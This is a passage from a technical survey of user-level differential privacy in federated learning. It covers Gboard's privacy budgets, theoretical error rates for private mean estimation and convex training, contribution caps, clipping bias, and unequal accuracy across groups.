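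Daly and colleagues counted more than thirty models in 2024, with ε ranging from 0.994 to 13.69, so a Gboard user's protection depends a lot on the language and the feature. The following next-word models from 2023 all had a noise multiplier of 7 and a cohort of at least 6,500.

| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Largest possible minSep | Actual minSep | maxP | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
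| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 127 | 54 | 8 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 498 | 212 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 647 | 526 | 3 | 0.35 |
| US English, before the longer timer | 13 million | 2,800 | 2,000 | 371 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 2,553 | 909 | 3 | 0.45 |

Only the Spanish model came close to the largest possible minSep. Google can't measure the population exactly, and many factors affect how fast training runs, so choosing the best timer is hard.

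The private models were about as useful as the ones they replaced, or better. When they replaced neural networks trained without differential privacy, users picked the suggested words 0.39% less often in US English and slightly more often in Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English. Five European models improved accuracy by 8 to 12%, but they replaced much simpler models based on counts of word sequences, so that improvement is poor evidence of how privacy affects accuracy.

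Google cut roughly 1,000 rounds of training by pretraining on public text, which also reduces the number of times each phone takes part. With one million phones and a cohort of 6,500, going from 3,000 rounds to 2,000 lowers the limit on maxP from 20 to 14. With 16.6 million phones, the same change lowers the limit from 2 to 1.

After pretraining, accuracy sometimes fell in the first few rounds of training on users' data before it recovered. Xu and colleagues also found it hard to continue training a pretrained model that used the same word representations for input and output, a common way to make a model small enough for a phone. They used separate representations instead.

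### What this means for small language communities

A language with fewer users tends to get a weaker guarantee, a worse model, or both. The next-word model for Portugal was trained for 530 rounds, compared with 3,600 for Brazil, yet its ρ was four times as large. The gap remains even with the better noise of BLT, which Google used to train models that re-rank candidate words, released with ε = 1.23 for Brazil and 8.19 for Portugal.

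For a language with only 100,000 phones, a cohort of 6,500 would limit minSep to 15 rounds, and a phone could take part up to 67 times in 1,000 rounds. A smaller cohort would lower that maximum but make the average update noisier. If developers can't meet their privacy target even with the largest possible cohort, Xu and colleagues advise them to add more noise and accept a less accurate model. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* also describes small populations as a particular challenge.

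But population size doesn't explain all the differences. According to McMahan and colleagues, Google released a Spanish model for Mexico with ε = 11.58 and one for Argentina with ε = 5.73, although Xu and colleagues had estimated that Mexico had more than twice as many phones. They don't give a reason. Mexico's next-word model from 2023 had a minSep of 343 rounds, while its population would have allowed about 1,500, so a longer timer could probably have given at least that model a stronger guarantee.

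## How much accuracy must user-level privacy cost?

Gboard's private models lost little or no accuracy, but Google could train them on millions of phones. Theorists ask more generally how much accuracy even the best algorithm would lose, given the number of users, the amount of data each one holds, and the privacy budget. They look for an upper bound, which is an error that some known algorithm does not exceed, and a lower bound, which is an error that no private algorithm can avoid on the hardest data the assumptions allow. If the two match, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, researchers call the result the minimax rate.

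Most of this work assumes n users with m examples each, where each example is a vector of d numbers with length at most 1. The examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and the algorithm has to estimate its mean. Only the accuracy results rely on the examples being independent draws from one distribution, since the privacy guarantee must hold for any data.

Gradient descent averages the gradients of many examples at every step, so researchers can turn a good method for estimating an average privately into a good private training method. They can prove the most about convex problems, where the error surface is shaped like a bowl and going downhill always leads to the best model. These problems include linear and logistic regression but not neural networks.

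### Hiding one user among similar users

Suppose the 1,000 people in the phone survey now record their hours on 100 days each. Each person's average can still be anything from 0 to 10 hours, so one person can still move the overall result by 0.01 hours. The simple method therefore needs as much noise as it did with one answer per person, even though there is 100 times as much data.

Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, showed how to use the extra days to reduce the noise. If everyone's days come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 hours, a person's average over 100 days has a standard deviation of only 0.2 hours. Almost all 1,000 averages then lie within 0.7 hours of the true value. Their method has two steps:

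1. Use part of the privacy budget to find a narrow interval that contains almost all the personal averages. The algorithm does this with a noisy version of the median.
2. Move any average outside the interval to the nearer end, average the results, and add noise in proportion to the interval's width.

If the interval is 1.4 hours wide, one person can move the result by 0.0014 hours instead of 0.01, so the second step needs about a seventh of the noise. In general, the averages of m examples lie within about 1/√m of each other, so the noise can shrink by the same factor.

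For vectors, the algorithm first applies a random rotation. This spreads each vector's length evenly over its d coordinates, so the interval for each coordinate can be narrower by a factor of about √d.

The method stays private even if people's data differ widely, because no one person can change the result by more than the interval's width divided by n. But the result may then be wrong, because many people's averages will fall outside the interval.

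### What the formula predicts

Without constants and logarithms, the error of the best user-level algorithm is

1/√(nm) + √d/(nε√m).

The term 1/√(nm) is the sampling error, which would be present even without privacy. The other term is the error that privacy adds. Levy and colleagues gave an algorithm that estimates averages with this total error and proved that no algorithm can do substantially better.

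With 10,000 users, 100 examples each, 100 dimensions and ε = 1, the sampling error is 0.001. The table compares it with the privacy error under three approaches. The example-level figure comes from treating the million examples as a million users with one example each.

| Approach | Privacy error | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Example-level DP | √d/(nmε) | 0.00001 |
| User-level DP, using the users' similarity | √d/(nε√m) | 0.0001 |
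| User-level DP, ignoring it | √d/(nε) | 0.001 |

User-level privacy adds √m times as much error as example-level privacy if the algorithm uses the similarity, and m times as much if it doesn't. In this example, the added error is a tenth of the sampling error in the first case and equal to it in the second.

The missing constants are large, though. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the simple method needs noise of length about 0.011. With Levy and colleagues' published constants and a 1% allowed failure probability, their algorithm would add noise of length about 0.5, and it would need more than 200,000 examples per user to beat the simple method. Their theorem shows how the error changes as the dataset grows, but it is little help in choosing an algorithm for a dataset of this size.

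### More users or more data from each

Doubling the number of users halves the privacy error, but achieving the same reduction with more data per user takes four times as much data from each. The next table divides a million examples among different numbers of users, again with d = 100 and ε = 1.

| Users | Examples per user | Sampling error | Privacy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
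| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Levy and colleagues recommend collecting data from more users rather than more data from each user, however similar the users are. Adding users always reduces the error due to privacy, but if users differ arbitrarily, collecting more data from the same ones may not reduce it at all.

The two errors are equal when n = d/ε², which is 100 users in this example. With fewer users, privacy is the main source of error no matter how much data each user has. With many more, privacy adds little error compared to sampling. An algorithm that ignores the users' similarity needs n = dm/ε², or 10,000 users, to reach the same point, and that number rises with every additional example per user.

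### From word counts to model training

Liu, Suresh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions*, took up the question that Kairouz and colleagues' survey had raised. They wanted to estimate the probabilities of k symbols, such as words, with a total error of at most α. The obvious method adds up everyone's counts and then adds noise. It needs about

k/(mα²) + k/(εα)

users. For 1,000 words, 100 words of text per user, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is 1,000 users for sampling and another 10,000 for privacy. Longer texts reduce only the 1,000. Liu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better if it only sees the summed counts.

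An algorithm that receives each user's counts separately can work with fewer users. If a word makes up a fifth of all text, it will appear about 20 times in a person's 100 words, and rarely fewer than 8 or more than 32 times. The algorithm can limit each person's count to roughly this range, whereas in a plain sum one person could add anything from 0 to 100. This reduces the number of users needed for privacy to about k/(√m·εα), or 1,000 in the example.

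Levy and colleagues extended the idea to vectors and to training. After the first training step, the model depends on the users' data, so some user's gradients might be unusual for that particular model. They therefore required the users' gradients to be close together for every possible model at once. In the worst case, this raised the privacy error for convex training to d/(nε√m). In the running example that is 0.001, so the similarity no longer helps.

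Their method also needed at least √d/ε users, because it estimated each coordinate separately and each estimate got only a small share of the privacy budget. *Tight and Robust Private Mean Estimation with Few Users* (Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan, 2021) reduced this to about log(1/δ)/ε, whatever the dimension. Its algorithm picks a whole vector at random, strongly favouring vectors close to many users' averages. It only considers vectors near at least one user's average, because vectors far from all of them take up so much more space that it would otherwise almost always pick one of those. To hide whether a single user made a vector eligible, it sometimes returns no answer.

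Bassily and Sun (2023), in *User-level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, removed the extra factor of √d from the training error. They pointed out that the noise already keeps the model from depending much on any one user. Compared with a model chosen in advance, the chance that the user's gradients are unusual grows by a factor of at most e^(2ε), plus δ. However, their algorithm again needed more than √d/ε users, as well as a smooth loss function and a limit on m.

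*On User-Level Private Convex Optimization* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) removed the smoothness condition and made the minimum number of users independent of the dimension. But its algorithm took too long to run on large problems, and the error grew faster than necessary as ε became smaller.

Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, were the first to combine the optimal error with a small number of users and a manageable running time. At each training step, their algorithm does the following:

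1. It checks, with some noise, that most users' average gradients are close together, and stops if they aren't.
2. It counts how many users' gradients are near each user's gradient. It keeps a user who has at least two-thirds of all users nearby and drops one who has fewer than half. In between, it decides at random, with a higher chance of keeping users who have more neighbours.
3. It averages the gradients it kept and adds noise in proportion to the distance that counts as close.

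The choice is random to protect privacy. Replacing one user could push many others past a sharp cut-off at once, but with gradual probabilities it changes the expected number of affected users by at most two.

For a single average in the running example, this method needs about 150 users and adds noise with a length of roughly 0.008, compared with 0.011 for the simple method. With 10,000 examples per user, its noise would fall to about 0.0008, while the simple method's would stay at 0.011.

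Speed remained a problem. *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) reports that earlier algorithms needed at least (nm)^(3/2) gradient computations for smooth losses and (nm)³ for others, where n is the number of users and m is the number of examples per user. For a million examples in total, that is a billion computations for smooth losses and 10¹⁸ for others. The paper's new algorithms need about 5.6 million for smooth losses, and about 100 million for others if the examples come from 10,000 users.

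### Data with rare, very large values

All these results assume that no gradient exceeds a fixed length. That is unrealistic for many problems. In a model that predicts house prices, one palace can produce a gradient thousands of times larger than usual, and the error bounds grow with the largest possible gradient. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, assumes instead that the gradients are not too large on average. The average squared length is at most G₂², and the average of the k-th power is at most G_k^k, for some k of 2 or more. A larger k means that extreme values are rarer. The best possible error then has three parts:

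G₂/√(nm) + G₂√d/(nε√m) + min{ G₂·(√d/(nmε))^(1/2), G_k·(√d/(nmε))^(1−1/k) }.

For training, this is multiplied by the diameter of the set of allowed models. The last part is the error from hiding rare, large values. In the running example, with G₂ = G_k = 1, it is about 0.003 for k = 2, three times the sampling error, and about 0.0002 for k = 4.

This part depends only on the total number of examples, so extra data per user helps as much as extra users. This is probably because very rare values seldom occur twice in the same person's data, so hiding the person is not much harder than hiding a single example.

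Asi and Liu's filter is not enough for such data, because it can drop users whose averages contain a rare but important value. Lowy uses the filter on half of the users to find a rough centre, then clips the other users' averages around that centre. In training, the algorithm releases only the noisy average of the clipped gradients, so it does not need to add noise to the centre.

The table summarises the results for convex training, without constants and logarithms.

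| Result | Privacy error | Users needed | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | d/(nε√m) | √d/ε | Smooth loss |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | d/(nε√m) | 1/ε | Smooth loss |
| Bassily and Sun | √d/(nε√m) | √d/ε | Smooth loss, limited m |
| Asi and Liu | √d/(nε√m) | 1/ε | Limited gradient length |
| Lowy | √d/(nε√m), plus the cost of rare values | 1/ε | Limits on average gradient size only |

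Lowy also proves a matching lower bound for small enough δ, which determines the optimal rate for these convex problems up to logarithmic factors. The best rates for δ = 0 are still unknown. The algorithm is slow, since it needs about (nm)² gradient computations, or 10¹² for a million examples. Lowy reports no experiments and leaves practical algorithms for large models to future work.

### The minimum number of users

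With too few users, no amount of data per user is enough. Suppose four hospitals want to publish an average that could be any number, and an algorithm is guaranteed to be within 1 of the right answer with probability two-thirds.

If every hospital's data is at 10, the algorithm must return a number near 10 at least two-thirds of the time. By group privacy, replacing all four hospitals' data can reduce this probability by a factor of at most e^(4ε), apart from the δ terms. So even if all the data is at 0, the algorithm must sometimes return a number near 10. The same argument applies to 20, 30, 40 and so on without end, with the same minimum probability each time. These probabilities would add up to more than 1, so no such algorithm exists. Allowing an error of 1,000 instead of 1 doesn't help, because the same argument works with values spaced further apart.

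The argument breaks down when there are enough users for the accumulated δ terms to matter. Esfandiari and colleagues proved that no finite error bound is possible if

n ≤ log(1/δ)/(3ε),

as long as δ ≤ ε². This rules out groups of up to four at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and groups of up to 76 at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Many cross-silo federations are smaller than that, so they can't protect whole organisations this strongly and still promise a useful answer to a question like this.

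The range of possible values is often known, as it is for hours in a day, so the error is finite. But Levy and colleagues proved that the error is still at least proportional to e^(−εn), where n is the number of users, even if every user has unlimited data. With ten users, e^(−εn) is only 0.00005 at ε = 1, but 0.37 at ε = 0.1.

Above the minimum number of users, large amounts of data per user can make up for having few users. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi, 2021) shows that about log(1/δ)/ε users are enough to learn any type of rule for sorting examples into two classes, provided that type can be learned privately at all. Each user learns a rule from their own data using random numbers shared by all users, so users with similar data almost always choose the same rule. A private vote then picks the most common one. Kareem Amin and colleagues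 had conjectured in 2019, for a somewhat different setting, that such a result was impossible. The method needs a lot of data from each user, and its running time can grow exponentially with the complexity of the rules.

### When users are not alike

Real data breaks the assumptions in two ways. One person's examples depend on each other, and different people's examples come from different distributions.

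The dependence within one person's data seems to be the smaller problem. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (Gupta, Guzmán and Ullah, 2026) studies sequences in which each item depends on the one before it, as in a very simple model of text. If the sequences are long enough to visit every state often, the number of users needed for privacy still falls with the square root of a sequence's length. But all the users follow the same chain, which for text would mean that everybody writes the same way.

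If users can differ arbitrarily, the benefit of more data per user disappears. Xiang and colleagues proved a lower bound for fitting a model to the data that n clients actually hold. In their setting, G measures how much the clients' average gradients differ from one another. Without constants, the squared length of the remaining gradient, which would be zero at the best model, is at least

d·G²·log(1/δ)/(ε²n²).

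This formula doesn't depend on m because, in the worst case, each client holds m copies of a single example, and the example differs from client to client. A thousand copies contain no more information than one, but the algorithm still has to hide all of them. User-level privacy for nm examples is then the same problem as example-level privacy for n examples.

The results for similar users fit the same formula. If all the data comes from one distribution, the users' average gradients differ by about 1/√m. Substituting this for G and taking the square root gives √d/(nε√m) again, apart from the logarithm. So the accuracy lost to privacy seems to depend on how much the users' averages differ, and more data per user helps only as far as it brings them closer together.

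In the phone survey, suppose a person's hours vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 hours, and people's long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of 1 hour. Averages measured over m days then have a standard deviation across people of √(1 + 4/m) hours. This is 2.2 hours for one day of data, 1.4 for four days and 1.02 for 100 days, and it never falls below 1. After the first week or two, more days of data hardly reduce the necessary noise. Levy and colleagues' guarantees allow small differences between users' distributions, but only much smaller ones than in this example.

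### What malicious clients add

Xiang and colleagues also allow f of the n clients to be malicious, meaning that they can work together and send any updates they like. The bound then becomes

(f/n)·G² + (1 + f/n)·d·G²·log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²).

The term (f/n)·G² would remain even without privacy, because honest clients differ from one another and a malicious client can pass for an unusual honest one. If 10% of clients are malicious, this term is 0.1·G² whether there are 100 clients or a million.

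Malicious clients also increase the accuracy lost to privacy, by about 36% when they make up 10% of clients. This is because there are fewer honest clients to hide among, and the noise makes suspicious updates harder to recognise. In a large federation, though, the loss from privacy becomes very small, and malicious clients are the main limit on accuracy.

Malicious users do much less damage when the honest users' data come from the same distribution. In that case, Esfandiari and colleagues' algorithm keeps its error near the optimum even if an attacker controls the data of 49% of users, at least when the number of users is small compared to √d.

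Xiang and colleagues give an algorithm that comes close to their lower bound for strongly convex problems, in which the error surface curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The server blends each client's message with the previous round's noisy result before combining the messages. This gives each new message less weight, so the server needs less noise to hide it. The method uses central DP, so clients must trust the server.

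### What remains unproved for neural networks

Training a neural network by reducing its loss step by step may end at a model far from the best one. Levy and colleagues' theorem for non-convex problems is therefore weaker. It shows that their algorithm reaches a model where the gradient is small, and that the part of the remaining squared gradient due to privacy shrinks in proportion to 1/(n√m). A small gradient means only that small changes to the model bring little improvement. Xiang and colleagues and *DP-FedSOFIM* also prove only this kind of result for non-convex problems. In *DP-FedSOFIM*, the remaining gradient depends on the noise and on the distortion from clipping, and the paper explicitly does not claim to find the best deep network.

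The lower bounds don't determine how much accuracy a particular network must lose either, because they apply to the hardest data, on which all d dimensions matter. The loss in practice can be much smaller, as it was in McMahan and colleagues' 2017 experiment on a model with 1.35 million parameters. The experiment used DP-FedAvg, which doesn't search for a common centre, so the closest formula is the one that ignores similarity. At ε = 4.6, that formula predicts a privacy error more than ten times the sampling error, yet the private model nearly matched the one without privacy.

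That comparison is rough because it leaves out constants and treats words as independent examples, but it suggests that √d greatly overstates how hard this network is to train. One possible explanation is that only a few directions matter for accuracy, so most of the noise does little harm, but none of these theorems proves that.

The algorithms in the theorems also differ from those that companies use. Asi and Liu's filter compares every pair of users' gradients. With 6,500 phones, that would be 21 million comparisons in every round, each covering all the parameters of a 6.4-million-parameter model. The server would need to see each phone's update separately, which rules out secure aggregation.

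## What happens when users hold unequal amounts and different kinds of data?

Most of the theory so far assumes that every user has the same number of examples, but phones and hospitals hold different amounts. The 2021 survey identified this uneven case as the least understood, especially when nobody knows in advance how much one user might contribute. Researchers have since made good progress on computing totals and averages, but much less on training neural networks.

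### How much of one user's data to keep

Developers can cap the number of records each person contributes. A high cap means more noise, as a high clipping norm does. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bounding User Contributions* that a low cap biases the result because it cuts data from the most active users, who often behave differently from occasional users.

Suppose an app has 99 users with 10 records each and one user with 10,000. Its developers want to publish the total number of records, which is 10,990. They count at most T records per person and add noise from a Laplace distribution, which gives a guarantee with δ = 0. The average size of this noise is T/ε. At ε = 1, three possible caps give:

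| Cap | Records counted | Records discarded | Average size of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,990 | 0 | 10,000 |

Raising the cap from 10 to 100 includes 90 more records but makes the noise ten times as large. No cap in the table gives a useful total. One person holds 91% of the records, so an accurate total would reveal whether that person is in the data.

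Amin and colleagues show that the expected error is at most

T/ε + Σ max(0, x_i − T),

where x_i is the number of records that user i holds. Raising T by one adds 1/ε to the noise and saves one record for each user above the cap. The best cap is therefore the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest contribution, no matter how far the top users are above it. In the example the two effects cancel exactly at ε = 1, and the bound is 10,000 for all three caps. At ε = 0.5 the best cap is 10, and at ε = 2 it is 10,000.

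This is a reason not to cap at the median, a common rule of thumb. Amin and colleagues tested several rules on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. At ε = 0.01, the best cap for estimating the total affects only about 100 people, while the median cuts the contributions of nearly half. No fixed percentile did well at every ε. But the result is about totals and doesn't show that the median is a bad clipping norm for model updates, where a larger learning rate can partly make up for shorter updates.

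The cap on each person's contributions can leak information if developers choose it by looking at the data. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), on measuring online advertising, uses part of the privacy budget to compute a noisy percentile of the contributions per person, which becomes the day's cap. For histograms over a bounded set of categories, *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives a way to choose a cap that comes within a factor of two of the best one. *Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard cut-off with weights on the data points.

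Newer work relies less on assumptions about the data. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) compares many ways of limiting the number of records per user, their values, or both, and identifies the one with the smallest worst-case error when estimating an average. That strategy also did much better than a well-known earlier one when the samples came independently from one distribution. Ding and colleagues' method for separate record and user budgets addresses a different problem. A designer who has to allow for a million records per person might divide each person's budget by a million, even if nobody in the dataset has more than 100. Their truncation makes the error depend, up to logarithmic factors, on the actual dataset instead of the million-record limit.

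Data that exceeds a limit can sometimes be used later. For running averages, Kalinin and colleagues suggest holding back a frequent contributor's next observation until enough observations from others have arrived.

To apply a cap, a company also has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete, as *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out. Federated learning mostly avoids this, since each phone can cap its own data.

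### Weighting by user or by example

A developer also has to decide whose errors count. Let F_k(w) be the average error of model w on the data of user k, who holds n_k of the n examples, and let N be the number of users. Weighting by example means minimising

Σ (n_k/n) · F_k(w),

and weighting by user means minimising

(1/N) · Σ F_k(w).

The original federated averaging algorithm weights each user's update by their number of examples. The private version weighted all users equally in its 2017 experiment. *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity* (Cummings, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the unweighted average over users as the standard objective in federated learning.

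Weighting by example and weighting by user can give very different answers. Suppose each record in the app example is a word suggestion on a keyboard. The 99 light users accept 10% of their suggestions, and the heavy user accepts 50%. The acceptance rate is 46% when weighted by example and 10.4% when weighted by user. If the record counts are public, the heavy user's choices can change the example-weighted rate by 91 percentage points, but the user-weighted rate by only one. Weighting by user is therefore much easier to combine with user-level privacy.

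A cap moves the result from one target towards the other. The rate is 10.4% with a cap of 10 records, the same as the rate by user, and 13.7% with a cap of 100, which matches neither target. Which target is better depends on the product. A model that minimises errors per word typed serves heavy typists best, while one that weights people equally may make more mistakes in total.

Amin and colleagues study training with the by-example target and find a loss of accuracy that more data doesn't remove. One person might always supply 5% of the records, however large the dataset becomes. If the cap grows with the dataset to keep the full 5%, the noise never becomes negligible. If the cap stays fixed, the person's share shrinks towards zero and the model moves away from the target. This bias disappears only if every candidate model does equally well on everyone's data.

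In Amin and colleagues' simulations with very unequal users, the best cap affected only two to eight users, and the remaining error was well above zero. They suspect that no other method can avoid this error, but leave the question open.

### Averages when people differ

Equal weights are wasteful in another way, because an average of 10 records says less about a person than an average of 1,000. Cummings and colleagues look for better weights. In their model, each user i has a personal rate p_i, such as the share of suggestions that person accepts. These rates come from a distribution with mean p and variance σ_p², and the goal is to estimate p. If a user has k records, the variance of that user's own average is

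p(1 − p)/k + (1 − 1/k) · σ_p².

Only the first part shrinks towards zero as the user supplies more records.

Without privacy, the best weights are proportional to one over this variance. If p is 30% and people's rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a user with 10,000 records gets only three times the weight of a user with 10. In the app example, the heavy user's share of the weight falls from 91% to about 3%. Each person counts for at most roughly 1/σ_p² records, which is 100 here.

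The private algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes one record from each user in the tenth of users with the least data, and computes a rough, noisy estimate of p. It estimates σ_p² privately from a few of the users with the most data.
2. It uses these estimates to calculate a weight for each remaining user, and limits the largest weights.
3. As in Levy and colleagues' method, it moves outlying personal averages to the edge of an interval. Here the interval is narrower for users with more data, because their averages should be more precise.
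4. It adds up the weighted averages and adds enough noise to hide any one user's contribution.

Cummings and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, their estimator's variance is within a constant factor of that of an ideal private version with known variances. That ideal version is close to the best possible unbiased estimator.

The paper compares its new weights with the usual approach in earlier theory, which drops the half of users with the least data and uses only the median number of records from each of the rest. In an example with 10,000 users, 100 have 10,000 records each, the others have one each, and everyone has the same underlying rate. Ignoring constants, the typical error at ε = 1 is 0.01 with the median rule and 0.001 with the new weights.

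The guarantee holds only with enough users, because the largest contribution can be at most about nε/log n times the median. In the app example the ratio is 1,000, which would require roughly 20,000 users instead of 100 at ε = 1. If the number of records per person is also secret, the limit drops to about nε²/log n, and the algorithm needs an extra private test to check that its noise is large enough.

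A more serious restriction is that the amount of data a user has must be unrelated to what that data looks like. If people who type a lot also accept more suggestions, giving them extra weight biases the estimate towards their behaviour. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold in some settings, for example when some writing styles are wordier than others.

### Clipping when users pull in different directions

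In model training, the server works with users' updates rather than simple averages it can weight. It limits the size of each update to the clipping norm, which can change the model's final parameters even without any noise.

Consider a model with a single parameter w and three users. The best value for two of them is 0, and for the third it is 3. Weighting by user, the best compromise under squared error is w = 1, where two pulls of size 1 balance one of size 2. If each device takes j local steps that each cover a tenth of the remaining distance, a user whose best value is x sends the update

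(1 − 0.9^j) · (x − w).

With one local step per round, the third user's update is never longer than 0.3, so a clipping norm of 1 has no effect and the model settles at 1. With 20 steps, each device covers 88% of the distance to its own user's optimum. The model would still settle at 1 without clipping, but with a clipping norm of 1 the server shortens the third user's update, and the model settles at 0.57. With a clipping norm of 0.1, it settles at 0.06, because the third user has little influence.

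*On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) notes that the average of clipped updates is biased in general, and more so when the clipping norm is low. Differences between users' data also slow federated averaging for a given number of local steps. Taking fewer local steps would reduce the clipping but require more rounds, each of which uses privacy budget.

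The effect may be smaller in real networks than this example suggests. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) found that clipped federated averaging can work surprisingly well even when users' data differ substantially, partly because the clients' updates become similar in several popular types of network. The bias depends on how the updates are distributed, so developers can't predict it from the differences in the raw data alone.

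### Who loses accuracy

If clipping limits what the model learns from unusual users, average accuracy can stay high while some people get a much worse model. The best-known evidence comes from *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network on handwritten digits, with only 500 examples of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, the network recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With example-level DP at ε = 6.23, it recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s.

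Clipping and noise caused this only in combination, since accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either one alone. A typical batch contained two or three 8s, whose gradients were large because the network had not learned them yet. Clipping shortened those gradients, and the noise then drowned out what was left. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English, which were also rare in their training data.

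Their only federated experiment gave mixed results. They trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The private and ordinary models both predicted about 18% of words correctly. The private model did worse for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, about equally well for people with larger vocabularies, and much better for people with very small ones. The last result is an artefact. Many of these people posted mostly emojis and symbols, which they had replaced with a single placeholder that is easy to predict.

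The privacy in this experiment was also nominal, because the reported noise and clipping norm give a noise multiplier of only about 0.01. With 10,000 users per round, the same noise in the average would correspond to a multiplier of 1. The experiment can still indicate how that larger system would behave, but only if cohort size does not affect who loses accuracy.

Later studies confirmed that the gap often widens, but not always. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an even larger effect on unbalanced digit data, where accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for the rare digit and 7 for the others. On two datasets about people, however, the minority didn't always lose more accuracy.

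In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues suggested that much of the problem came from poor tuning. Earlier experiments had reused settings that worked well without privacy, and the gap didn't necessarily appear when de Oliveira's team tuned the private model separately. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on six datasets with example-level DP at ε = 5. The tasks included predicting income, bar exam results and re-arrest, and classifying faces and digits.

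Privacy lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Separate tuning narrowed the gap on three datasets but eliminated the widening on only one, the re-arrest data. On the employment data, privacy widened the gap in two measures of how well the model ranks people, but not the gap in accuracy.

So tuning is worthwhile, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem. It also uses some of the privacy budget, which Demelius and colleagues did not account for in their experiments.

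Other remedies change the clipping. The 2020 paper on removing disparate impact gives each group its own clipping norm, but the trainer must know who belongs to which group. Another method scales all gradients by the same factor, which preserves their relative sizes. This method narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets that Demelius and colleagues tested, whether or not they tuned the settings.

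Adaptive clipping can increase the bias toward the majority's data. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple average in which 60% of the values are near 0 and 40% are near 1. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink. The clipping norm falls with the median gradient norm until every value has practically equal influence, and the estimate ends at 0 instead of 0.4.

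Zhao and colleagues set a minimum for the clipping norm. In tests on images with example-level DP, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary adaptive clipping, and by 5 compared with a fixed norm. The same rule for adapting the norm is used for whole users' updates, so a minimum seems sensible there too, although they didn't test it.

Some federated methods reduce the gaps directly. *PUFFLE* (2024) adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the training objective, which lowered disparities overall and on most clients' own data. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) combines a different correction with differential privacy. At ε = 0.05, this reduced the disparity within clients from 0.287 to 0.076, while accuracy fell from about 85% to 82%. Without privacy, the corrected model had almost the same accuracy but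 a disparity of only 0.019, so comparing average accuracy alone would have missed the effect of privacy on disparity.

To find such gaps, the server needs some information about clients' group membership. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, propose that each client add noise to its group membership before reporting it. The error in the measured gap falls quickly as more clients take part, so a large federation can check for unequal accuracy without learning anyone's group with certainty.

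Nearly all the evidence on unequal accuracy comes from example-level training. User-level privacy could plausibly make accuracy more unequal, since it hides all of a person's data and needs more noise to do so, but large cohorts reduce that noise. Experiments on rare digits can't show whether the effect is stronger at the user level.

### What personal models can recover

A single shared model has to suit everyone, but a phone can adapt it to its owner's data and store the adapted model only on the device. The owner already knows that data, so the adaptation needs no noise.

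Joint differential privacy describes this arrangement formally. Let A₋ᵢ(D) be everything that users other than i receive. The definition requires that, for any D and D′ that differ only in user i's data,

P(A₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Joint DP lets user i's own output depend on user i's data without limit. If the shared model satisfies user-level DP, personal models that stay on their users' devices satisfy joint DP. Every other user's device combines the shared model with that user's own data, which is post-processing with respect to user i's data. Even if all the other users compared their models, they would learn no more about user i than the shared model reveals.

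How much this helps depends on how much data a person has, as the model by Cummings and colleagues shows. Suppose again that people accept 30% of suggestions on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. Each phone estimates its owner's rate from its own records, the shared average, or the best combination of the two. The table gives the typical error in percentage points if privacy adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to the shared average.

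| Records on the phone | Own records only | Combined with the exact average | Combined with the noisy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

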